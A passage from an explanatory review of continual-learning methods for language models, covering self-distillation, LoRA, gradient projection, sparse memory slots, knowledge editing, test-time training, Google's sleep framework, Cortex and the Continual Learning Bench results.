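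SDPO takes only slightly more time per step than GRPO, since recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing new answers. It can also learn before the model has solved a problem even once. On very hard programming problems, it found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO.

SDPO forgets only slightly less than GRPO. After the model was trained on the programming task, its average score on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues did not then train the model on a second task.

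Idan Shenfeld co-wrote *RL's Razor* and the SDFT and SDPO papers, so they are not independent confirmations. Other researchers have been more cautious. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured gaps of four to seven points. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's predictions as the complete solution, which favours plasticity over stability, and describes a way to set a less extreme target. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say it is still unclear when a teacher's token-by-token signal helps and when it harms.

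*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that distillation preserved skills well but had trouble replacing outdated facts. The researchers altered both methods, so this is not a clean replication. Their SDFT teacher is just the model from the previous stage, and what they call SDPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Still, a teacher that gives an outdated answer a high probability could plausibly make that answer hard to replace.

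### Training a model to write its own lessons

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, the study-material method mentioned earlier, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a new passage and writes several sets of notes about it, such as lists of the passage's implications. For each set, a copy of the model is fine-tuned on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the notes that produced the copy that answered best.

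After training on the passage alone, Qwen2.5 7B answered 33.5% of such questions correctly. Adding the model's own notes to the training raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning improved the notes enough to raise it to 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

Each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to test, because a copy of the model had to be trained and questioned. Good notes also didn't prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model a few times in a row, its scores on the earlier passages declined. The reward measured only how well the model learned the new passage, so the training didn't favour notes that preserved old knowledge.

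### Adapters

All of these signals can train either the whole model or part of it. The most common way to train only a part is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. B and A are narrow matrices, and only they change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has a B of 4,096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. This saves a great deal of memory in training. It saves less computation, because each step still has to run the whole model forwards and pass the error back through it.

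Freezing the original weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, because the model adds BA to its calculation for every input. In the earlier two-weight model, freezing the weights at (1,1) and training an adapter on the second example would produce the adapter (−1,0). The answer to the first example would then fall from 2 to 1, as it did without an adapter.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. The models usually learned less with LoRA, but they also forgot less of what they already knew. LoRA's low-rank updates limit how much training can change the model, which limits both learning and forgetting.

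A developer can avoid interference completely by training a separate adapter for each task and never changing the old ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of isolation leads to a growing collection of modules and less transfer between tasks. Something also has to choose the right adapter for each request, which is difficult if a user moves from refunds to payroll in one conversation. Merging the adapters into one removes the need to choose but can bring the interference back.

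### Projection away from old directions

The two-weight model can learn its second example without losing the first if it moves in the right direction. Gradient projection removes the part of a step that would change old answers:

g′ = g − (g·u)u

Here g is the gradient and u is a vector of length 1 that points along an old input. If there are several old directions, the method subtracts one such term for each.

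The old input was (1,1), so u is (1,1)/√2. The new input (1,0) gives a gradient along (1,0), and subtracting the part along u leaves (0.5, −0.5). Steps in the opposite direction lower w₁ and raise w₂ by the same amount, moving the weights from (1,1) to (0,2), where both answers are correct. Plain training and elastic weight consolidation both missed this solution.

In a real network, the method runs old examples through each layer and stores the main directions of the signals. O-LoRA (Xiao Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to adapters. It trains a new adapter for each task and pushes it towards a right angle to the earlier ones. With a T5 model of about 770 million parameters, average accuracy after four text-classification tasks was about 76%, compared with 66% for adapters without this constraint and 80% for training on all the tasks together. After fifteen tasks, the three figures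 were about 70%, 61% and 76%. The method adds little computation, but the number of adapters grows with each task.

Each old task uses up some directions. Protecting both examples in the two-weight model would leave no room for a third. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 independent directions, so if every task took 40 of them, the layer would be full after about a hundred tasks. Developers can protect fewer directions per task, but the model will then forget some of what it learned. Projection also blocks helpful overlap, since an update can no longer improve an old skill along a protected direction. Finally, projection depends on finding the right directions, which it failed to do reliably in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

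### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning starts from a model built to store some of its knowledge in separate places. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer of a 22-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights rather than vectors computed from the current text. For each token, the model performs four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots with the best-matching keys and combines their values.

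Some slots help with almost every sentence, for example with grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does:

1. Before fine-tuning, it runs 1,000 batches of pretraining text through the model and records which slots each batch uses.
2. For each batch of new material, it counts how often the model uses each slot.
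3. It gives slot i the score (uses of i / all uses in the batch) × ln(1,001 / (background batches that use i + 1)).
4. It updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

This is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines have long used to find the words characteristic of a document. A slot that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores ln 1, which is zero, however often the new material uses it. If a slot appears in only nine, the formula multiplies its share of uses by ln 100.1, or about 4.6.

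Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using a batch of 64 wordings for each, and updated only 500 slots per step. The model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions then dropped by 11%. For the same amount of new learning, the score dropped by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with full fine-tuning. They found the same pattern when they trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia passages and updated 10,000 slots at a time.

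The model forgot more when the researchers updated every slot that a batch used, or picked slots by use alone.

The standard model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the general-knowledge questions to begin with, so even a large percentage drop is small in absolute terms. The memory slots were also trained with a different algorithm from the other methods. When all the methods used the same algorithm, the slots still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The researchers don't compare training times.

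A more practical problem was that the model had to be pretrained with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models. It reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting on factual questions, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning. The idea therefore works beyond the original model, at least for facts. The paper also tests scoring slots by KL divergence, which preserved more of the model's old abilities when the new material gave only a weak signal.

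Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fetching documents into the context window is already a natural solution for facts. They want agents to get better at programming from their own experience, but did not test this. A fact may fit into a few hundred slots, but it is much less clear that the ability to debug a program, or to tell that a paragraph is wrong for a magazine, would fit into so few.

### Editing one fact

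Knowledge editing needs no training run. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a matrix in the middle of the network as a store that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v with information about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, it first finds a value that would make the model name Rome, then calculates a new matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

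Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. C describes which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse makes the change smaller in those directions. With the old input (1,1) and the new input (1,0), the weights come out close to (0,2), the result of projection. An edit takes seconds. In tests on models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, single edits mostly succeeded and left unrelated facts unchanged.

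Problems arise as edits accumulate, because overlapping keys let each edit disturb earlier ones and ROME calculates C only once, before any editing. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models forgot gradually as edits built up and then collapsed abruptly. MEMIT, a later version of ROME, stored 10,000 facts in a 6-billion-parameter model, but it calculated all of them together, whereas users' corrections come one at a time. Calculating the edits together avoids much of the problem for the same reason that the two-weight model could learn both of its examples when they alternated.

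Even single edits may work less well than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues let edited models answer questions freely, whereas earlier tests had fed the models parts of the correct answer during scoring. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds projection to protect existing knowledge. In their tests, it handled 2,000 edits made in batches of 100.

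Editing also tends to change only the targeted sentence. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better than any of the editing methods they tested.

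## Architectures with fast and slow memory

A weight update large enough to store a fact after one exposure also tends to disturb other knowledge. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles this conflict with two learning systems. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus replays old episodes to the neocortex, partly during sleep, so the neocortex learns from new experience mixed with older material.

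They were responding in part to the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen had found. To show the problem, they took a small network trained on facts about birds, fish and plants, and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained the network only on the penguin, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, it learned more slowly and retained its earlier knowledge.

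A transformer already has something like a fast and a slow memory. The key-value cache records each token immediately, and the weights hold general knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as opposite ends of a range, because the cache changes with every token and the weights never change after training. An ordinary transformer has nothing between them and doesn't replay the cache's contents into the weights.

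### Fast weights

Fast weights change while a model reads and serve as its short-term memory. The slow weights around them stay fixed and determine what to write. The simplest version is a matrix W that should return a value v when the model multiplies it by a key k. Many recent models update it with the delta rule:

W ← W − (Wk − v)kᵀ

Before the update, the memory returns Wk for the key k, so its error is Wk − v. If k has length 1, the updated matrix returns exactly v. The update is a gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1.

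Suppose that the values are single numbers and that W = (1,0), which stores the value 1 under the key (1,0). The model then has to store 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory currently returns 0.6 for that key, so the error is 0.6 and the new weights are

(1,0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

They return 0 for the new key, as they should, but only 0.64 for the old one. A fast memory therefore has the same interference as the two-weight model, for the same reason.

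Keys at right angles to one another would avoid this, but if each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles. The memory matrix might hold 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of the same length caches 256 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the matrix after 64 tokens.

### Training on a text while reading it

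Test-time training replaces the single matrix with a larger set of weights and updates them with gradient steps on the input. In Yu Sun and colleagues' 2024 version, a small network inside each layer learns to reconstruct a value from a key, both computed from the same token.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses the loss for predicting the next token instead. It introduces the idea with a transformer that has no attention layers. Since such a model sees only the current token, it can learn little more than which token tends to follow which. But it can gain a memory if it takes a gradient step after each token:

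Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t and η is the learning rate. After reading "Dr Okafor" a few times in a report, the model becomes more likely to predict "Okafor" after "Dr". The full version also has attention over a window of recent tokens and updates only some of its feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. "End-to-end" means that pretraining includes these weight updates, so pretraining finds starting weights that work well after the updates. On text of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted text about as well, but the full-attention model was much better at finding a single detail in a long text.

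Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted to add fast weights to models that already exist. They chose the last matrix in some of the feed-forward blocks and kept the other weights fixed. The model processes a chunk of text with the current matrix, then updates it:

W ← W + η Σₜ vₜzₜᵀ

The vector zₜ is the matrix's input at token t, and the target vₜ is a learned blend of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones in the chunk. This target is meant to make the matrix's output resemble what comes next. Feng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this raises the probability of the correct continuation when an earlier phrase reappears, whereas reconstructing the current token hardly helps. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own internal state at the next token as the target, which removes the need to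 learn a separate one.

Unlike the delta rule, Feng and colleagues' rule doesn't subtract what the memory already returns. In the earlier example, writing a value of 0 would change nothing, and the memory would still return 0.6 for the second key. But because the updates add up, processors can calculate them for many chunks at once.

The method still requires some training in advance. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the fast weights. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, where attention already works well, the score fell from 96.6% to 96.1%.

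Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google published at the end of 2024, combines attention with a separate memory network M. For each token, the model calculates

S ← ηS − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient, used as a measure of surprise, is large when the memory returns something far from v. S carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, so the memory also records what follows an unexpected event. The forgetting rate α shrinks everything already stored. If α stayed at 0.01, a memory would fade to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and to almost nothing after 1,000. The model sets new values of α, η and θ for each token, so it can learn to forget less when the text is important.

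### Memories with different lifespans

Titans has one memory that changes with every token. Hope, a later model from the same group, adds a chain of feed-forward blocks that change at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 5,000 and the last every 10,000. Each block adds up its gradients until its next update and then applies them together. A fast block can adapt to the current conversation, while a slow one changes only in response to lasting patterns.

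In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) present this as part of a broader view of a model as a set of nested learning problems. They hoped it would "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In their 2026 paper, they make the more modest claim that Hope's updates can postpone forgetting but use the same limited capacity, and that forgetting can still occur when the blocks' updates coincide.

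Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced cartridges in 2025. A cartridge is a small key-value cache trained by gradient descent to represent a collection of documents, while the model's weights stay fixed. The model first writes conversations about parts of the collection. Training then adjusts the cartridge's keys and values to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions on these conversations with the cartridge and its predictions with the relevant text in context. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that cartridges could match ordinary in-context learning with 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 246 GB cache calculated earlier for a million tokens would shrink to about 6.4 GB.

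| Design | What changes | When | Loss | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test-time training | A small network in each layer | Every token or small batch | Reconstructing the current token | Starts afresh |
| End-to-end | Some feed-forward layers | Every batch of tokens | Predicting the next token | Starts afresh |
| In-place | Last matrix of some feed-forward blocks | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens in the best runs | Matching upcoming tokens | Resets at each new document |
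| Titans | A separate memory network | Every token or small batch | Recall error | Starts afresh |
| Hope | A chain of feed-forward blocks | On a different schedule for each block | Any training loss | Can remain in the slow blocks |
| Cartridges | An artificial cache | Before use, once per collection | Matching the model with the text | Remains as a file |

Zhoubian and colleagues classify Titans, Nested Learning, and the end-to-end and in-place methods as "long-term" memory, meaning that information can affect the model over a long stretch of text, though not necessarily beyond the session. A developer could save the fast weights of any of these models and load them again the next day. But during training, these models started each text from the same weights, so that training didn't teach them to accumulate months of updates.

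A cartridge lasts, but it covers a fixed collection and works only with the model it was made for. When a user explains something new, adding it takes another round of training, and until then the model has to rely on the context window.

### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues add the transfer from fast to slow memory that Hope lacked. An early version of their paper appeared in September 2025 and the main version in June 2026. Google Research announced the method more widely in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026. Researchers had tried similar ideas on smaller problems. In *Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning* (2024), a classifier stored recent examples in a short-term memory while "awake" and replayed them during "sleep".

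The new framework uses a mixture of experts, a layer made up of several small networks with a router that chooses which of them process each token. When a fast block is due for an update, the model stops taking in new text and does the following:

1. It calculates the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block.
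3. It makes a student with the fast block already updated, that block's temporary experts cleared and the new expert in place. The model in its old state is the teacher.
4. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. It applies the update, clears the fast block's temporary experts and switches the new expert on.

The new expert therefore learns to make up for what the fast block is about to lose. If the fast block updates every 1,000 tokens and the slower one every 10,000, the slower block collects ten new experts before it updates. The model then passes their contents to a still slower block and clears them.

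No outside data is available during sleep, so the student trains on text that it and the teacher generate. Part of the objective is on-policy distillation. Behrouz and colleagues found that this gave the student the teacher's knowledge but didn't teach it to use that knowledge well, so they added a reward for continuing the teacher's texts in a similar way:

r = γ · s + (1 − γ) · (1 − z/n)

Here s is 1 if a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The variable z is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and n is the length of the longer one. With γ = 0.5, a 20-token continuation that has the right meaning but needs five edits scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The second term is zero if there are too many edits.

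"Dreaming" follows consolidation and extends SEAL, the method that trains a model to write its own study notes. The model writes several texts about a passage or task, and at each layer the router also uses one random expert to bring in unrelated knowledge. The method keeps the texts with the largest training gradients, plus a few random ones, then tests and rewards them as SEAL does. Someone still has to supply the test, although the paper describes this as learning without human supervision.

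The experiment on new facts used the same passages and questions as SEAL. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
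| Without selecting texts by gradient | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which Behrouz and colleagues adopted from SEAL. With 200 passages, the full method scored 3 points higher than SEAL on 974 questions. Random variation in the questions would give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the advantage is plausible but not large.

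The random expert is meant to imitate the strangeness of dreams, which some researchers think helps people generalise. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) points out that Behrouz and colleagues didn't compare distorted replay with undistorted replay. Their closest comparison is a version without the random expert, which scores 0.9 to 1.5 points lower than the full method.

For mathematics, the researchers used only consolidation, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three competitions, the 8-billion-parameter model started at 61.4% and reached 64.8% with sleep, 63.1% with GRPO and 63.0% with on-policy self-distillation from worked solutions. Sleep scored 63.7% without the added capacity and 63.2% without the imitation reward. These scores average 16 attempts per problem, but each competition has only 30 problems, so the 1.1 points gained from the added capacity amount to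 about one problem in 90.

The test of abstract puzzles is even smaller. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had 11 puzzles to train on and 8 to solve, all from a set that excluded puzzles too hard for the standard setup. With five attempts per puzzle, Sleep succeeded 32 times (80%) and SEAL 29 times (72.5%).

The experiments on sequential learning test forgetting more directly. Behrouz and colleagues taught models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to sort customer requests and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived in stages. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, in-context learning and a method with a separate learner. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Models that used in-context learning lost most of their gains when they had to handle both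 languages. Hope kept more of its gains with each additional level of consolidation, and with three levels it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

Cartridges and supervised fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning in at least one of the two languages. This is odd for cartridges, because two separate cartridges can't overwrite each other. Perhaps the researchers trained a single cartridge on both languages in turn.

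Hope also remained accurate at up to 10 million tokens on BABILong, a test of finding and combining facts in very long texts. Titans was comparable up to about 1 million tokens but did much worse on longer texts. All the small models, including Hope, had been trained on the task and did far worse without that training.

The paper tests only short sequences, with two languages and a few stages of classification, and doesn't report how repeated sleep affects general abilities such as programming or following instructions. Capacity could also become a problem. To keep the network's size fixed, the researchers suggest including the extra experts from the start and switching them on only when needed. But the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to, so a model that slept every night would eventually run out of extra experts.

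Sleep takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps, but fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Cortex

*Cortex*, from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, needs no special architecture. The context window serves as the fast store and the feed-forward layers of an ordinary model as the slow one. The method transfers the contents of a document, a set of instructions or a summary of past attempts as follows:

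1. The model reads the material and writes questions for which it might be useful.
2. It answers them with the material in its context.
3. A student without the material learns to reproduce the answers. Only newly added weights change.
4. At the next update, the earlier additions stay frozen. The model answers some of its old questions again, and these answers join the training data.

The last step replays questions without storing the original documents. For agent tasks, the questions and successful attempts come from the training environment instead. The loss compares the student with the teacher in two ways:

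L = β · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + α · mean(h_student − h_teacher)²

The term p is the probability of each next token, and h is the model's internal state after each layer. The full version also has a temperature setting. Unlike self-distillation fine-tuning, Cortex trains on answers generated before the update, so the student doesn't need to generate new ones during training.

The added weights come in two forms. The "synaptic" form puts low-rank adapters on the feed-forward matrices. The "structural" form adds new hidden units next to the existing ones. Adding one unit to each of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers creates about 737,000 new weights per update, because each unit has three sets of 5,120 weights. A developer can merge both forms into the model's ordinary layers.

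The researchers measure what share of the context gap the model recovers and what share of its other performance it retains. If a model scores 40% without some notes, 80% with them, and 72% without them after consolidation, it has recovered 32 of the 40 points, or 80% of the gap.

The tests used models from 4 to 120 billion parameters and covered recall of new facts, use of unfamiliar programming libraries, agent tasks, changes of persona, and refusal to discuss certain people. The longest sequence was 50 factual updates to Qwen2.5-14B. After all 50, the structural form had recovered 88.9% of the gap and retained 99.8% of other performance, while the synaptic form had recovered 80.6% and retained 97.2%. The best of the older methods, the knowledge-editing method ROME, recovered 28.5%.

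Cortex was much better at making a model repeat a fact than use one. With the structural form, the model stated the new facts correctly 95.3% of the time but correctly answered only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference. With the synaptic form, the figures were 95.6% and 30.7%.

Replay was essential. With replayed questions, both forms still answered more than 96% of direct questions about the earlier facts after 25 further updates. Without replay, the figure fell to 40.5% for the structural form and 8.0% for the synaptic form. The earlier additions were all still in place and frozen, but later additions had changed the signals that reached them.

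Other ablations tested which layers to train and how to train them. Updating the attention layers as well as the feed-forward ones reduced both recovery and retention by about 4 points. On programming libraries, the structural form recovered 23 points more of the gap than ordinary LoRA trained on the same data to match the same teacher. Matching the internal states improved retention but sometimes reduced recovery. Adding more units per fact didn't help.

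Results on other tasks varied a lot. In ALFWorld, a text-based test of household tasks, Qwen2.5 did better after consolidation than with the notes in its context, recovering 128% to 133% of the gap. However, it retained only about 88% of its other abilities. GPT-OSS-20B recovered about the whole gap with either form, but it retained 95% of its other abilities with the structural form and only 23% with the synaptic form. When the same model had to learn 15 programming libraries together instead of one at a time, recovery fell from over 90% to between 45% and 59%.

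The researchers wrote the contexts by hand and, where necessary, adapted them to each model to make sure they helped. None was longer than about 2,000 tokens, and the 15 libraries together came to only about 5,000. A deployed system would have to extract such lessons from its own messy conversations. At one update an hour, the structural form would also add about 6.5 billion weights in a year, nearly half the size of the original 14-billion-parameter model, and the list of questions to replay would grow too. The researchers leave pruning and merging these additions to future work.

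### Outside checks and use in products

The delta rule has been adopted more widely than the other methods outside the research groups that developed it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, use versions of it in about three-quarters of their layers. This is good evidence that it works as short-term memory in models with tens of billions of parameters. It reduces the compute needed to process long texts, but the memory starts empty in every conversation, so nothing carries over from one to the next.

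At least one outside group has tested Titans. In 2025 Gavriel Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, because Google had not published code, and evaluated it on filling in hidden words, forecasting and recommendations. The memory network consistently improved on attention alone, but the complete model didn't always beat established methods. *Select-TTT* (2026) extends In-Place TTT by making its updates depend on the query, but this is not a replication of the original experiments.

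The results for the sleep framework and Cortex come from their own authors. Behrouz and Mirrokni also co-wrote the papers on Titans and Nested Learning, so the comparison between Hope and Titans is between two architectures from the same group. Other researchers have had little time to repeat the work, especially on Cortex, which dates from 15 October 2026.

Neither paper describes a product that uses its method. This is weak evidence about what companies do in private, because they publish little about the design of their main models. Anthropic has committed to leaving the weights behind each Claude model name unchanged, which seems to rule out lasting updates from use.

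## What comparisons of the methods show

Most results so far come from tests that the method's inventors chose. In August 2026, Parth Asawa, speaking for himself and his colleagues, guessed that almost any three papers on continual learning would evaluate it in completely different ways. That year, several groups compared different methods on the same tests, using measures meant to separate learning from general ability.

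### Backward transfer, forward transfer and gain

Suppose a model learns K stages in order, and researchers test it on all of them after each one. R(i,j) is its score on stage j after training on stages 1 to i, and R(0,j) is its score before any training. Backward transfer is the average change on earlier stages after the model has learned later ones:

backward transfer = 1/(K−1) · Σ [R(K,k) − R(k,k)], for k from 1 to K−1

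Suppose a model learns three stages in sequence. It scores 70 on the first and 60 on the second right after learning each, then 50 and 55 after the third. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −20 and −5, which is −12.5 points. The third stage doesn't count because no training followed it.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages help with later ones that the model hasn't trained on yet:

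forward transfer = 1/(K−1) · Σ [R(k−1,k) − R(0,k)], for k from 2 to K

If a model scores 30 on the second stage and 40 on the third when untrained, and 36 and 38 respectively just before training on each stage, forward transfer is (6 − 2)/2, or 2 points.

A model that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero, so the number is hard to interpret without the scores used to calculate it. The measure is also valid only if the old answers are still right, so tests of changing facts need separate questions about facts that stayed the same.

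Gain compares two runs of one system on the same problems. In one run the system keeps its accumulated experience, and in the other the researchers wipe it after every problem. The difference between the scores is the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

A system that scores 0.4 out of 1.0 without its experience and 0.6 with it has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.6, so its normalised gain is one third. Dividing by the possible gain favours systems that start high. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, while going from 0.2 to 0.5 counts as only 0.375, although the score rose three times as much.

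### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. Its 301 problems form six sequences, one each on fixing software bugs, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden regularity that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In poker, for example, one opponent calls every bet. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help in solving them.

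In the test using the database of Amazon reviews described earlier, a correct answer earns 1 point minus the share of the 15 exploratory queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. In the paired runs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.1 of 40 points when it kept its history and 8.2 when the researchers wiped it. That is a normalised gain of 44%, and 22.1 was the highest score among the twelve systems tested.

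The migration after question 20 makes some of this experience harmful. The researchers tell the agent about it, but some of the changes are hard to spot. For instance, the electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old price column. A query that the agent learned before the migration still runs and returns an outdated price without an error.

The table gives the June paper's percentages for ten of the twelve systems. A reward of 0 corresponds to GPT-5.4's score with no experience, and 100 is the maximum.

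| Model | What it keeps | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full conversation | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code's compacted history | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full conversation | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0's extracted facts | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex's compacted history | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27 |
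| GPT-5.4 | ACE's playbook | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full conversation | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context, meaning the whole conversation with no memory system, beats dedicated memory. This holds for the overall ranking, even though plain context is the simplest option and often the cheapest. Gemini 3 Flash with plain context gained 16.4% for under $8, nearly twice ACE's gain for about an eighth of the cost.

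The detailed results are less one-sided. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the same gain as plain context, and its reward was lower by much less than the margins of error (±6.4 and ±9.1 points). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did better than the full conversation. Plain context had the highest reward on only two of the six tasks, radio and patient survival. ACE came first at fixing bugs, the notepad at sales forecasting, and Claude Code at poker and the database task. The margins of error probably understate the uncertainty, because the researchers ran each system five times with its experience but only once without it.

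The test also suits plain context because its sequences are short, at 12 to 120 problems, and memory systems are mainly meant for histories too long to keep in full. Asawa said his group wants to try hundreds or thousands of problems, and that nobody knows whether plain context would still work well at that length.

Some systems did worse with experience than without it. In poker, five of the twelve won less when they remembered earlier hands. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands with no memory and 115 with its notepad. A system can also gain a lot from experience and still perform too poorly to be useful. On patient survival, Sonnet 4.6 with its notepad had the largest gain of any system but also the lowest score, because it had started from an even lower one.

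The sales task shows how an agent can misread feedback. After scoring 0.945, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, and forecast about 228 sales a year for five years. Its score fell to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. A person who had seen both results would probably have tried something in between.

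Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity to find out where it came from. They counted the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, such as a new poker opponent, as stability, because the system had only its older experience to draw on. They counted the rest as plasticity. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code adapted quickly, but GPT-5.4 with plain context kept almost nothing useful across a change. Asawa suggested that a model may rely on what it has already written down, which would make notes harder to correct than a raw record. This was an intuition, and the group has not tested it.

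None of the twelve systems changed its weights. Asawa expected methods that change weights to work best in the long run, but doubted that many existing ones could handle realistic tasks like these.

The totals on the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain differ somewhat from those in the paper. On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard showed a gain of 24.1% for Sonnet with plain context, level with Claude Code. The largest differences are in reward. Sonnet with the notepad has a reward of 13.2% on the leaderboard and 3.5% in the paper, and Opus 4.7 with plain context has 18.3% and 10.2%. The raw scores for the radio task are the same in both, so the totals are probably scaled differently. In the paper, both systems' average rewards are low mainly because of the patient survival task. Without it, they would be about 20% and 22%.

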